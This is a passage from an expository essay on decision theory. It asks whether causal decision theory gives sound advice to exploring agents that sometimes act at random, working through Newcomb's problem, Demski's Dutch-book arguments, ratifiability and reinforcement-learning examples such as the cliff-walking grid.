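Huttegger says that an agent acts with integrity if her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she considers correct. He finds that EDT and CDT still disagree only for agents who expect not to act with integrity. An exploring agent is one of these, because it knows that a random draw may determine its act.

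A defender of CDT who adopted Huttegger's position could set aside the exploring agent, but would also have to set aside the smoking lesion. The defender would lose even more if, as Lewis concedes, no Newcomb problem can arise for a fully rational agent. If CDT advises only fully rational agents, it would then have no advice in Newcomb problems that EDT could not also give.

### Using Lewis's premise against causal decision theory

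Demski's reply to Mennen, that CDT should advise any agent, relies on much the same premise as Lewis's reply to Eells. Lewis used the premise to defend a counterexample to EDT, while Demski uses it to construct a counterexample to CDT.

Demski had earlier considered the narrower view in *XOR Blackmail & Causality* (2017), where he described a position on which rationality requires self-knowledge, so the tickle defence succeeds and CDT and EDT agree for rational agents. He pointed out that some counterexamples to CDT also depend on agents who lack self-knowledge. CDT therefore could not be justified as a general remedy for that lack, since it does better than EDT in some cases and worse in others.

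One of Demski's own examples favours CDT. He considers the standard smoking lesion story inconsistent for followers of EDT, because if they all abstain, those with the lesion do not smoke more than anyone else. In his repaired version, half of a population of robots like smoking and gain 10 from it, while the other half lose 1 by smoking. A hunter destroys every robot that likes smoking, whether or not it smokes, and a destroyed robot loses 100. The robots use their desires to calculate the value of each act but have no other access to them, so they cannot learn by introspection which type they are.

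Suppose these robots follow EDT and smoke 1% of the time through exploration. If those that like smoking always smoked, smoking would be near-certain evidence of being on the hunter's list, so they would prefer to abstain. But if they smoked only when exploring, smoking would be no evidence of this, and they would prefer to smoke. They settle at smoking about 1.5% of the time. At that rate, a robot that smokes is about 60% likely to be one the hunter wants, compared with about 50% for a robot that abstains. The expected loss is therefore 10 higher given smoking, which exactly cancels the pleasure. So the robots that like smoking nearly always give it up to avoid bad news. If they followed CDT, they would smoke, and smoking would not make them more likely to die.

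A commenter responded with a case that favours EDT, and another participant retold it with a magic sword. Half the population is good and half is evil, and nobody can tell which they are. Using the sword is worth 10 to a good person and nothing to an evil one, but it afflicts any evil person who uses it with itching that costs 100. A good person who follows CDT leaves it alone:

cdt(take the sword) = 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −40

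Evil people have no reason to take the sword and do so only by accident. If they take it 1% of the time and good people nearly always do, only about one taker in a hundred is evil:

edt(take the sword) ≈ 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 9

A good person who follows EDT therefore takes the sword and benefits from it. The participant who invented the sword still thought CDT was right, because someone who might well be evil should not risk the itching. Demski called the original case an excellent example.

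Random exploration can also create an objection to EDT that self-knowledge does not remove. The title of Demski's 2017 post refers to a blackmailer who predicts the agent perfectly and sends a letter asking for money, say $1,000. He sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster has struck, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. Logicians call this "exactly one" condition XOR.

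Suppose that disaster strikes one time in a hundred and costs $1,000,000. The agent intends to refuse, but independently of the disaster, a draw would make it pay one time in a hundred. In 10,000 cases, the blackmailer sends 198 letters:

| | Letters sent | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | 99 | Refuses |
| No disaster | 99 | Pays |

Every agent that pays is safe, and every agent that refuses has suffered the disaster. So edt(pay) is −1,000 and edt(refuse) is −1,000,000, and EDT recommends paying. But paying cannot undo a disaster that has already happened, so CDT recommends refusing. The agent knows that it intends to refuse, but this doesn't change EDT's recommendation, because the correlation between paying and the disaster comes from the draw. Demski thought CDT should be able to get this case right.

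A causal decision theorist who refuses to discuss exploring agents would have to give up both this objection and Demski's repaired smoking lesion. Both rely on exploration to give each act a positive probability. If they are fair tests of EDT, a case with the same kind of agent is also a fair test of CDT.

Supporters of EDT face a similar charge of inconsistency if they dismiss the smoking lesion because its agents lack self-knowledge but fault CDT for its advice to agents who lack control over their acts. Demski largely avoids this charge because he does not offer his argument as a case for EDT. He could fault both theories for their advice to imperfect agents.

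### The case for leaving out exploring agents

A defender could still say that exploring agents are outside the theory's scope and give up those objections to EDT. *Decision Theory FAQ*, an online introduction, defines normative decision theory as the study of what an ideal agent with infinite computing power would choose, and leaves helping non-ideal agents to prescriptive decision theory. An ideal agent that prefers $100 to $1 takes the $100 every time. On this view, correcting an agent that occasionally takes the $1 because of a random draw is an engineering problem, and a theory of ideal choice need not explain how such an agent should allow for its own randomness.

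This is partly right. A recipe is not at fault if the oven switches itself off at random, and a good cookbook need not include instructions for such an oven. But the cook still has to decide what to make, and decision theory is supposed to apply to any decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Newcomb's problem against the complaint that it is unrealistic by arguing that decision theory should address all possible decision problems. It would be odd for the theory to cover a problem with a nearly infallible predictor but not one with a faulty oven.

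The encyclopedia also gives a defence of two-boxing that is hard to reconcile with refusing to advise imperfect agents. It distinguishes conditional rationality, which takes the agent's present circumstances as given, from nonconditional rationality, which also considers the influence of past mistakes on the act. Someone who failed to make herself a one-boxer before the prediction may have made a mistake, but two-boxing is still rational in her present circumstances. A theory that can advise her despite her poor preparation can also advise an agent despite its random draw, even if giving the agent that draw was a mistake.

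Perhaps the defender could distinguish agents who lack knowledge from agents who lack control. Decision theory exists to help people choose when they are uncertain, so it ought to cover a smoker who is uncertain about her own desires. But when an agent explores, a random draw replaces its decision, and the draw is not itself a decision. The defender could then keep the original smoking lesion, but not its repaired version, and exclude the exploring agent.

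But a lack of control need not make an agent irrational. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists the main assumptions of a defence like Eells's. One is that a rational agent's choices depend only on his beliefs, desires and deliberation. Another is that those choices need not be perfectly effective in determining what he does, and that he need not believe they are. For example, a perfectly rational archer can still miss. By that standard, an exploring agent that knows its own beliefs and desires and chooses its intended act sensibly may be ideally rational, even though it does not always do what it chooses.

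That possibility weakens the case for refusing, but it also gives the defender a better reply. Something besides beliefs and desires influences the choices of Lewis's partly rational agent. In the exploring agent, the draw may affect only what happens after the agent has chosen an intended act. CDT could then treat the draw like wind that blows an arrow off course, as another cause of the outcome that the agent does not control. The defender would accept that CDT must advise the exploring agent, but would dispute what its advice is about.

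### Decision theory for non-ideal agents

Refusing would also leave CDT with very few agents to advise. *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* points out that people are often uncertain of their own beliefs and desires, and even of which acts are available to them. Someone who understood decision theory perfectly could still be unable to work out what she ought to do. This does not prove that CDT is wrong, since the debate about utilitarianism showed that a standard can apply to people who cannot use it, but it does make it harder to defend the claim that CDT is only for ideal agents.

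Some philosophers have tried to relax the idealisations one at a time. Paul Weirich's book *Realistic Decision Theory* (2004) seeks rules for nonideal agents in nonideal circumstances. Weirich also edited an issue of *Synthese* on realistic standards for decisions, which included Pollock's *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem* (2010). Pollock argued that both standard arguments about Newcomb's problem are incomplete. He completed one of them by considering how the predictor makes its prediction, and concluded in favour of a form of CDT. A causal decision theorist can therefore study agents with limited powers without expecting the results to count against the theory.

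There may be principled ways to narrow a theory's audience. In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) argues that the core requirements of orthodox decision theory can be justified only to agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts, not to everyone who wants to achieve their ends. This restriction depends on what an agent wants, and an agent that explores at random could want stable dispositions as much as any other, so the restriction would not exclude it merely for exploring. A defender of CDT who wants to exclude such an agent needs a restriction that follows from the theory's purpose, and it is not enough that the agent is built differently from an ideal one.

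### Whether advice should allow for future lapses

If CDT does advise the exploring agent, it needs a way to treat the agent's later behaviour. Moral philosophers dispute a similar problem, and *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) introduced the standard example.

Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, so the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, though he could. If he declines, someone else will write a decent review. Let the outcomes be worth 10 if he accepts and writes, 6 if he declines, and 0 if he accepts and doesn't write.

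Possibilists hold that Procrastinate ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. Actualists hold that he ought to decline, because of what he would actually do if he accepted. Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, and they granted the awkward result that he ought to accept and write, yet ought not to accept.

Actualism is usually criticized for excusing people from their obligations because of their own vices. The objection to possibilism is that following its advice can be disastrous. An editor who knows Procrastinate well would be dismayed to see him take the possibilist's advice, since she would end up with no review.

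CDT, as we have defined it, is actualist. The professor's later behaviour is an effect of accepting, so the causal expectation of accepting includes the chance that he never writes. If his probability of writing is p, then cdt(accept) is 10p and cdt(decline) is 6, so he should accept only if p is greater than 0.6. Sven Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* applies similar reasoning to belief. It argues that an agent who is uncertain whether it will revise its beliefs correctly can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information.

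Suppose an exploring agent prefers the left of two paths, but the draw has a 1% chance of sending it right. Going right would cost it $100. Someone offers to insure it against this for 50 cents. The insurance pays out $1 on average, so an actualist would advise buying it.

A possibilist should recommend the insurance too, because possibilist advice depends on what the agent can do. Procrastinate can write the review but won't, whereas the exploring agent cannot guarantee that it will go left, since the draw is part of its situation and not a lapse. Going left without insurance would save the 50 cents, but only someone who ignored the draw would advise the agent to refuse the insurance. That advice would cost it an average of 50 cents each time.

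The two views do differ over how advice should treat the agent's later choices. Suppose the agent can foresee that if it buys the insurance for 50 cents, it will foolishly sell it back for 10 cents before the draw. The actualist advises the agent not to buy, which saves it 40 cents. The possibilist advises it to buy the insurance and keep it, since it can do both.

This disagreement arises only if selling is a mistake by CDT's standard. If CDT recommends the sale, a defender cannot blame the lost 40 cents on the agent's weakness. Demski's charge is that CDT recommends both the purchase and the sale.

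## Describe the exploring agent: what it chooses and what it believes about its acts

Whether CDT recommends both the purchase and the sale depends on the exploring agent's options and on what it believes about its own acts. These beliefs matter because a bookmaker needs an act that the agent might do and for which cdt(a) and edt(a) differ.

### Intended acts as options

An ordinary agent in Newcomb's problem chooses whether to take one box or two. An exploring agent chooses only which of these to intend, because a random draw may replace the intended act. Causal decision theory (CDT) should therefore evaluate the agent's intentions.

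Assume for now that an act has the same results whether or not the agent intended it, and that the draw is unconnected with anything else the agent cares about. The causal expectation of intending an act i is then:

cdt(intend i) = (1 − ε) × cdt(i) + ε × (average of cdt(a) over all available acts)

The first part applies when the agent does not explore, and the second when it does. The second part is the same whatever the agent intends, so it does not affect which intention is best. In a single choice, the agent should intend whichever act has the highest causal expectation, just as if it never explored.

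For example, take Newcomb's problem with an even chance that the million is in the closed box, and an epsilon of 0.02:

cdt(intend to one-box) = 0.98 × 500,000 + 0.02 × 500,500 = 500,010

cdt(intend to two-box) = 0.98 × 501,000 + 0.02 × 500,500 = 500,990

The advantage of two-boxing falls from $1,000 to $980, because 2% of the time the agent's intention makes no difference. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses a slightly different rule, in which an exploring agent draws only from the acts it did not prefer. The ranking stays the same under that rule too, as long as the agent does its intended act more often than any particular alternative.

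Both assumptions can fail. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that an exploring agent can do the same act in two ways, by choosing it or by triggering its exploration code. These could take different amounts of computing time, and one might be easier for an onlooker to predict. If the results differ, the agent needs a separate value for each way of doing the act. And if the draw is connected with something else that matters, the agent should compare its options using its beliefs about the occasions when it does not explore, because its intention has no effect when it explores.

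### Walking beside a cliff

The prospect of later random draws can change which act is best now, though a draw made now does not. Sutton and Barto (2018) illustrate this in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook on machines that learn from rewards, with an agent that crosses a grid beside a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for every move and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. It can move up, down, left or right, and with probability 0.1 (its epsilon) it picks a move at random.

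The shortest path runs along the cliff's edge. A quarter of the random moves there are downward, so the agent has a 2.5% chance of falling on each move. Over ten moves along the edge, the chance of at least one fall is:

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22

Walking one row further from the edge adds only two moves, one up and one down, and a single random step from there does not take the agent over the edge.

The book's section on *Q-learning* compares that method with another, Sarsa, on this grid. Both keep an estimated value for every move from every square and revise it after the agent makes that move. Q-learning revises the estimate towards the reward just received plus the value of the best move from the next square. Sarsa instead adds the value of the move the agent actually makes next, which is sometimes random.

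Q-learning therefore estimates how good each move would be if the agent never explored again. It learns the path along the edge, and the agent occasionally falls off because it still explores. Sarsa estimates how good each move is for an agent that keeps exploring, and it learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. The Sarsa agent collects more reward during training, even though Q-learning has found the best path for an agent that does not explore. If the designer gradually reduced epsilon, both agents would eventually take the shortest path.

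CDT's advice to the exploring agent agrees with Sarsa. Walking along the edge puts the agent where a random step can send it over, so the causal expectation of walking there has to include the possible falls. CDT treats Professor Procrastinate's future delays in the same way. CDT may still be right to recommend the edge to an agent that doesn't explore, since that agent is in less danger there.

The formula for a single choice still holds on every square, but cdt(a) now depends on where each move leaves the agent when the next draw comes. Likewise, in a sequence of trades with a bookmaker, the value of the first trade has to include the effects of the agent's later choices and draws.

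### Jeffrey's gap between decision and performance

Philosophers had separated choosing an act from doing it long before anyone applied CDT to exploring machines. In the first edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey advised agents to maximise what this report calls the evidential expectation. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, cases like Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that this advice was sometimes wrong. Jeffrey wanted to correct it without bringing causation into his theory, so in 1981, and again in the book's second edition in 1983, he required that a decision be ratifiable. Rabinowicz (1988), in *Ratifiability and stability*, explains this requirement as a maxim to make decisions that one can ratify after making them.

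To apply the maxim, an agent imagines that she has decided on an act and asks whether she would rather perform a different one. This requires her to think that she could decide on one act and perform another. Jeffrey allowed for slips of this kind, and an exploring agent makes them by design.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem always foresees what the agent decides but never foresees a slip. Her expectations, in dollars, are:

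| | She then does one-box | She then does two-box |
|---|---|---|
| She decided to one-box | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| She decided to two-box | 0 | 1,000 |

If she has decided to one-box, she would prefer to slip and take both boxes, so that decision is not ratifiable. If she has decided to two-box, she is content to carry it out. Jeffrey's test therefore recommends two-boxing using only ordinary conditional expectations.

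But if the predictor also foresees slips, an agent who decides to one-box and slips will find the closed box empty and leave with $1,000. She would rather carry out her decision, so one-boxing passes the test. The test excludes one-boxing only if the predictor does not foresee the slip.

Skyrms observes that Jeffrey never defined ratifiability precisely, and proposes a definition that uses causal expectations. Write cdt(b | a) for the causal expectation that b would have if the agent learned that it does a. Then a is ratifiable if and only if, for every available act b:

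cdt(a | a) ≥ cdt(b | a)

An act is ratifiable if it is still best by CDT's standard once the agent is sure it will do it. One-boxing is not ratifiable with either predictor. An agent that is sure it will one-box is also sure that the million is there, so by CDT's standard it could get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

A problem can have several ratifiable acts or none. Skyrms imagines a "nice demon" that predicts which of two acts an agent will do and, if it is right, pays the agent 1 for the first act or 2 for the second. Both acts are ratifiable, even the one that pays less. A "mean demon" instead fines the agent 50 for the first act or 100 for the second if it predicted correctly. Neither act is ratifiable, because once the agent is sure it will do one, the other looks better. Death in Damascus has the same structure.

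Philosophers disagree about how much ratifiability should matter to a decision. Skyrms proves that if an agent's chosen act stays ratifiable until the agent is certain of doing it, and the probabilities of the states given each act change smoothly during deliberation, then the act has the highest causal expectation at the end. Rabinowicz once thought that ratifiability gave an agent some reason to choose an act, but by 1988 he had concluded that it gave none.

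Bell and colleagues adapt the idea to learning machines. They treat an agent's policy (the probability it gives each act) as its decision, and the act drawn from that policy as its performance. An agent with a fixed epsilon can choose only which act its policy gives most of the probability.

### Selten's trembling hand

The economist Reinhard Selten introduced slips into game theory in 1975 for a different purpose, to rule out plans that look good only because nobody will have to carry them out. Suppose a shop threatens a price war if a rival opens across the street. The war would cost the shop 2 more than sharing the market. If the rival is certain to stay away, the threat costs nothing, so planning to fight is as good as planning to share.

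Selten supposed that each player's hand might tremble, so that every available move has some small probability. If the rival opens by mistake 1% of the time, planning to fight lowers the shop's average payoff by 0.02, so the shop does better by planning to share. Selten then let the chance of a tremble approach zero and kept only the combinations of plans that remained reasonable as it did.

Exploration, like Selten's trembles, gives every act some probability. But Selten used trembles to test plans, not to estimate how often real players make mistakes, whereas an agent with epsilon set to 0.1 really does act at random one time in ten. Advice that is correct as the chance of a slip approaches zero may be wrong for that agent. In the cliff example, the path along the edge is best when exploration is rare enough, but not when the agent explores on a tenth of its moves.

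Selten also assumed that trembles at different points in a game are independent. But an exploration draw may not be independent of what other agents do, because a predictor might foresee the draw.

### Where the probabilities come from

After an exploring agent chooses its intended act, it still does not know which act it will do unless it can see the random draw first.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows why it can be dangerous for an act to have no chance of happening. An agent chooses between $5 and $10, and takes its probabilities from a simulated betting market. A trader with most of the market's wealth bets that taking the $10 would turn out badly, and the bet lapses if the agent takes the $5. The agent relies on the market's prices and takes the $5, so the trader never loses money and can make the same bet next time. If the agent sometimes explores, it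 takes the $10 often enough for the trader to lose money, and it learns to take the $10 all but a small fraction of the time.

An agent can also keep its acts uncertain by following the epsilon-chicken rule, under which it does any act it gives a probability below epsilon. Suppose epsilon is 0.01 and the agent gives one-boxing a probability of 0.001. The rule then makes it one-box, so 0.001 was a poor estimate. An agent with accurate beliefs about itself must therefore give each act a probability of at least about 0.01. A weaker chicken rule forbids the agent to do any act it can prove it will do. This prevents the agent from proving its choice in advance, but doesn't by itself set a minimum probability for the alternatives.

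Under the epsilon-chicken rule, the agent's own beliefs trigger the unusual act, so the agent needs no coin or random number generator. A predictor who could calculate those beliefs might foresee the act. If the agent instead explored by drawing from a physical random source, the draw would be much harder to foresee, even for someone with the agent's complete source code.

Demski prefers limited self-knowledge as the source of act probabilities, which does not require the agent to do anything it considers a mistake. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that deliberation can produce new information, which may change the rest of the deliberation. Probabilities from limited self-knowledge can therefore change as the agent thinks, whereas the uncertainty from the exploration draw remains after the agent has made up its mind.

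Suppose an agent knows that she will receive some information, update on it and choose an act with the highest causal expectation. Suppose she also knows which act she would choose after each possible finding. Skyrms proves that an agent with this much self-knowledge must already give every unratifiable act probability zero. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable act in Newcomb's problem, so she is certain from the start that she will two-box, and edt(one-box) is undefined.

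This supports Mennen's doubt that a CDT agent would have any chance of doing a less favoured act. Demski can reply that few real agents know themselves so well. An exploring agent avoids the result even if it knows itself this well, because it violates a different assumption. It will not always do an act with the highest causal expectation, and it knows this.

### Whether deliberation rules out prediction

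Some philosophers deny that an agent can have probabilities for the acts it is deciding between. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that decision theory should not use them. Isaac Levi later defended a similar view, often summarised as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

One of their arguments is about betting. Philosophers often measure someone's probability for an event by the price she would pay for a bet on it. Suppose a walker would lose $10 by going left instead of right, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $100 if she goes left. She would pay almost $90 for it and then go left, even if she had been sure a minute earlier that she would go right. So the price does not measure how likely she thought she was to go left.

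Spohn and Levi also argued that these probabilities are useless for making a choice. The walker needs to know how good each path is, not how likely she is to take it.

James Joyce, Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek have all defended act probabilities. In a 2002 paper, Rabinowicz examined both arguments and concluded that an agent can still predict its own acts while deliberating. Joyce answered Levi on behalf of CDT the same year, and Hájek published a further defence in 2016.

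A defender can answer the betting argument by making the stakes smaller. If the ticket pays one cent, the walker will not give up $10 to win it, so the price she accepts can reflect what she expects to do. This works less well if the two paths are exactly tied, because then even a cent could affect her choice. CDT itself also seems to need act probabilities in some cases, which counts against the claim that they are useless. In Death in Damascus, the traveller's estimate of where Death is waiting depends on how likely she thinks she is to stay.

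A related proposal is that deliberating agents should treat their acts as evidentially independent of the past. EDT would then recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because taking one box would be no evidence about an earlier prediction. According to Schwarz in *A dutch book against CDT?*, the best argument the philosopher Arif Ahmed finds for this proposal is that someone deliberating cannot separate the question of what she will do from that of what she should do. For example, a gambling addict knows that she has often given in before, which is evidence that she will gamble again but no reason to do so.

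Ahmed answers that "I will gamble" can express either a prediction or an intention, and that an agent should ignore such evidence only when forming the intention. Schwarz is unsure about that answer but also rejects the argument. Someone who doubts her own rationality can expect to do one thing while believing that she ought to do another. For an undecided agent in Newcomb's problem, the hypothesis that a reliable predictor foresaw one-boxing makes it more likely that she will one-box, but gives her no reason to do so.

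Exploring agents avoid much of this dispute. The betting argument depends on the walker's power to make the ticket pay. Suppose she intends to go right, but a random draw will send her left one time in a hundred. She cannot control the draw, so she can price a ticket on being sent left as she would price a lottery ticket. Spohn and Levi could still object to her assigning a probability to her intention, but they could consistently accept a probability of 0.01 for going left if she intends to go right.

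### What a rare act is evidence of

Even if edt(a) is defined, it may not reflect what would happen if the agent chose a. It is an average over the occasions when the agent does a, and if the agent never intends a, those occasions are all accidents.

Daniel Kokotajlo made this objection in a comment on Demski's post about XOR blackmail. His example was an agent that defects, taking advantage of a partner instead of cooperating. A partner who knows that the defection came from random exploration will probably forgive it, but is less likely to forgive an agent that decided to defect.

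We can put numbers on this. Suppose an agent earns $2 today by cooperating or $3 by defecting. Tomorrow it will earn $10 if its partner still trusts it, but only $2 otherwise. The agent always intends to cooperate, and its partner can tell whether a defection was an accident. The evidential expectations are:

edt(defect) = 3 + 10 = 13

edt(cooperate) = 2 + 10 = 12

EDT, applied to the acts in this way, recommends defecting. But if the agent follows this advice, its partner sees that the defection was deliberate, and the agent earns only $3 + $2 = $5. Kokotajlo concluded that exploration had made the conditional probability well defined but given it the wrong value. Demski agreed but still thought exploration might reveal something about how to reason about acts an agent does not take.

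CDT can make the same mistake if we evaluate the wrong option. The expression do(defect) represents an outside intervention, and a partner might forgive that too. The agent should instead evaluate the intention to defect, which causes the partner to lose trust and is worth about $5 if epsilon is small. The formula at the start of this section does not apply, because the intention has an effect of its own.

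The cosmic-ray case presents a different difficulty, since something besides exploration can make the agent do the rare act. Going right costs the agent 10, and a ray that sends it there costs another 1,000. Let r be the probability of a ray, and x the probability that the exploration draw sends the agent right. If the agent intends to go left, and we ignore the tiny chance that both happen at once, then:

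edt(right) ≈ −10 − 1,000 × r ÷ (r + x)

By contrast, cdt(right) stays at about −10. With a one-in-a-million chance of a ray, the evidential expectation depends on exploration as follows:

| Chance of exploring to the right | Share of trips to the right caused by a ray | edt(right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | −1,009 |
| 1 in a million | 50% | −510 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | −20 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | −10.1 |

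A commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT* suggested that if an agent is very confident of going left and then goes right, the problem is its model of the world, not EDT. The low value of edt(right) does depend on the agent's belief that it hardly ever goes right on purpose. If it usually intended to go right, rays would cause almost none of its trips there, and edt(right) would be close to −10. The value of −1,009 is accurate for the agent's accidental trips but much too low for a deliberate one.

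Frequent exploration solves the problem in the same way that random assignment does in a drug trial. When patients choose for themselves, the ones who take the drug may be sicker than the others. Assigning the drug by coin flip ensures that taking it is no evidence of how sick a patient was. Similarly, if an agent often goes right because of an unrelated random draw, going right gives it almost no evidence about cosmic rays.

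### Newcomb's problem with an exploring agent

The coin helps only if it is independent of everything else that determines the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that intends to two-box and has an epsilon of 0.02 will one-box with probability 0.01. For this agent, the difference between cdt(one-box) and edt(one-box) depends on what the predictor can foresee.

First suppose that the predictor reads the agent's intention perfectly but knows nothing about the draw. It always leaves the closed box empty. If the draw makes the agent one-box, the agent gets nothing:

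cdt(one-box) = edt(one-box) = 0

Now suppose that the predictor foresees the draw perfectly. The million is in the closed box on the 1% of occasions when the agent will one-box, and on no others. For the causal expectation, the agent holds that 1% fixed:

cdt(one-box) = 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

But if it learned that it was going to one-box, it would be certain of finding the million:

edt(one-box) = 1,000,000

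Even if the agent knows exactly what it intends and how it explores, cdt(one-box) and edt(one-box) still differ by $990,000. More generally, if the agent one-boxes with probability p, the difference is (1 − p) × $1,000,000. Rarer exploration widens this gap slightly, but the agent one-boxes less often.

Bell and colleagues describe a predictor that falls between the two. It knows the probabilities in the agent's policy but not the act that the agent will draw, and it fills the closed box with a probability equal to the agent's probability of one-boxing. They consider this realistic for AI systems, because someone with an agent's source code could work out how often it does each act, or estimate this by running the code many times, without being able to tell which act it will do next. With this predictor, the agent we are considering finds the million 1% of the time whichever act it does:

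| What the predictor foresees | cdt(one-box) | edt(one-box) | cdt(two-box) | edt(two-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intention only | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The probability of each act | 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| The act itself, including the draw | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 |

Foreseeing the draw also makes the evidential and causal values of two-boxing differ. If the agent two-boxes, it can be sure that the closed box is empty, so edt(two-box) is only $1,000. The causal expectation of two-boxing still includes the 1% chance of the million.

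A predictor could plausibly foresee the draw, because computers usually explore using pseudorandom numbers, which look random but come from a fixed calculation. Anyone who knows the calculation and its starting value can reproduce the sequence. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a predictor that has no more information than the agent and cannot tell when the agent will explore (the top row of the table), and a more powerful one that can (the bottom row). Schwarz makes a similar distinction for agents that remain undecided. Some predictors could foresee only that an agent will be undecided, while others could also foresee what it will end up doing.

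An unpredictable draw alone does not make cdt(one-box) and edt(one-box) equal if the agent is also uncertain of its intention. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to intend either act, and the predictor reads intentions but not draws. The chance of the million is then one half, so cdt(one-box) is 500,000. But the agent intended to one-box on 99% of the occasions when it does, so one-boxing is strong evidence of the intention that the predictor read, and edt(one-box) is 990,000. Both values fall to zero once the agent has settled on two-boxing and knows it.

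Exploration therefore makes edt(a) agree with cdt(a) if the agent knows what it intends and if, nearly every time it does a, it does so because of a random draw that is independent of everything a does not cause. These conditions apply to a single choice, but Demski also gives conditions under which an agent that makes many choices would learn to make the two expectations agree.

It is tempting to say that exploration gives all the agent's options a positive probability, but this is true only of its acts. An agent that is certain it intends to two-box gives no probability to intending to one-box. With the predictor that foresees the draw, both theories assign the same value to its actual intention:

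0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990

The evidential expectation of intending to one-box is undefined. The $990,000 gap is between two values of an act that the agent cannot choose for certain and will do only if the draw selects it. A defender of CDT can therefore say that the gap does not affect the agent's choice between intentions. A bookmaker can still exploit the gap if the agent buys and sells tickets whose payout depends on which act it does.

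## Work out what causal decision theory advises: the betting argument

Demski constructed a Dutch book against CDT in 2019 and an improved one in 2020. Both depend on when the agent trades a bet on its own act. Under CDT, the agent should price the bet by its ordinary beliefs if it trades before or after choosing, but by causal expectations if it trades as part of the choice. A bookmaker who deals with the agent at both times can profit from the difference.

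### The 2019 argument

*Dutch-Booking CDT* uses Death in Damascus, with a traveller who is equally likely to stay or leave. Suppose Death never mispredicts. By CDT's reckoning she has an even chance of surviving in either city, because her choice does not affect where Death has gone. As part of her choice, a bookmaker offers her a side bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if she survives:

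0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5

She accepts. Once she has acted, but before anything else happens, she is sure that Death is in the same city. The bookmaker offers her 0.5 in exchange for a promise to pay 3 if she survives, and she agrees because she is sure she won't have to pay. The two payments of 3 cancel out, so she has lost 0.5 whether she lives or dies.

She makes the side bet even if she foresees the later trade. The bookmaker will offer that trade either way, so when she chooses, the side bet still looks like a gain of 0.5. Demski grants that she would do better to stop herself from making the later trade, but assumes that she can't.

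In *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?*, Demski asked what assumptions would turn this sketch into a theorem. The cosmic-ray example showed that the sketch did not yet cover every gap between cdt(a) and edt(a). In that example, the agent loses 10 by going right and another 1,000 if a ray hits it. To exploit the agent's beliefs about rays, the bookmaker needs the agent to go right. Diffractor tried a side bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right without being hit. Going right is then worth −10 − 1 + 12 = 1, so the agent goes right on purpose, and its going right is no longer evidence of a ray.

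Demski responded by having one of the trades happen before the choice. The agent pays a millionth of a unit for a ticket that pays 2 if it goes right and a ray has struck. With a one-in-a-million chance of a ray, the ticket is worth two millionths. As part of its choice, the agent can sell the ticket back for a tenth of a millionth. An agent that goes left will sell, since the ticket is then worthless, and ends up nine tenths of a millionth poorer.

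But with these numbers, CDT does not recommend selling the ticket if the agent goes right. CDT puts the chance of a ray on that path at one in a million, so the ticket is still worth two millionths and the agent should keep it. Demski needed a bet that CDT would value at nothing whatever the agent did.

### The revised bet

The 2020 argument starts from any decision with an act a that has positive probability and for which cdt(a) and edt(a) differ. Let U be the utility from the original decision, before any bets. Just before the choice, the bookmaker offers to sell the agent a bet B:

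if the agent does a, B pays s × (cdt(a) − U)

if the agent does anything else, B pays nothing

Here s is 1 if cdt(a) is greater than edt(a), and −1 if it is smaller. If the payment is negative, the agent owes the bookmaker. The bet is that U will differ from cdt(a) in the direction of edt(a).

Before the choice, the agent expects U to average edt(a) on the occasions when it does a, so B is worth:

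P(a) × s × (cdt(a) − edt(a)) = P(a) × |cdt(a) − edt(a)|

This is positive. The bookmaker picks an amount d small enough that 2d is less than the bet is worth, and charges 2d. CDT recommends buying because the purchase does not cause the agent to do a, so the agent should price the bet by its ordinary probabilities, as it would a bet on the weather.

During the choice, the bookmaker offers to buy B back for d. This doubles the number of acts, because the agent can now do each original act with or without the sale. CDT values the bet under each act as follows:

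if the agent does a: s × (cdt(a) − cdt(a)) = 0

if the agent does anything else: 0

Each act with the sale is therefore better by d than the same act without it, so the agent sells. It has then paid 2d and received d, a loss of d whatever it does.

Subtracting U from cdt(a) fixes the cosmic-ray example. To three decimal places, cdt(right) is −10.001, because the calculation includes the small chance that a ray strikes anyway. The revised bet pays the agent 999.999 if it goes right because of a ray, and costs it 0.001 if it goes right without one. According to CDT, an agent that deliberately went right would almost certainly lose the 0.001, and this expected loss exactly cancels the expected gain from the one-in-a-million chance of winning 999.999. CDT now advises selling whichever path the agent takes.

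The exploring agent in Newcomb's problem, introduced earlier, offers larger sums. It intends to two-box but one-boxes 1% of the time, and the predictor foresees the exploration draw. For this agent cdt(one-box) is $10,000 and edt(one-box) is $1,000,000, so the bet pays U − $10,000 if it one-boxes. Beforehand the bet is worth:

0.01 × (1,000,000 − 10,000) = 9,900

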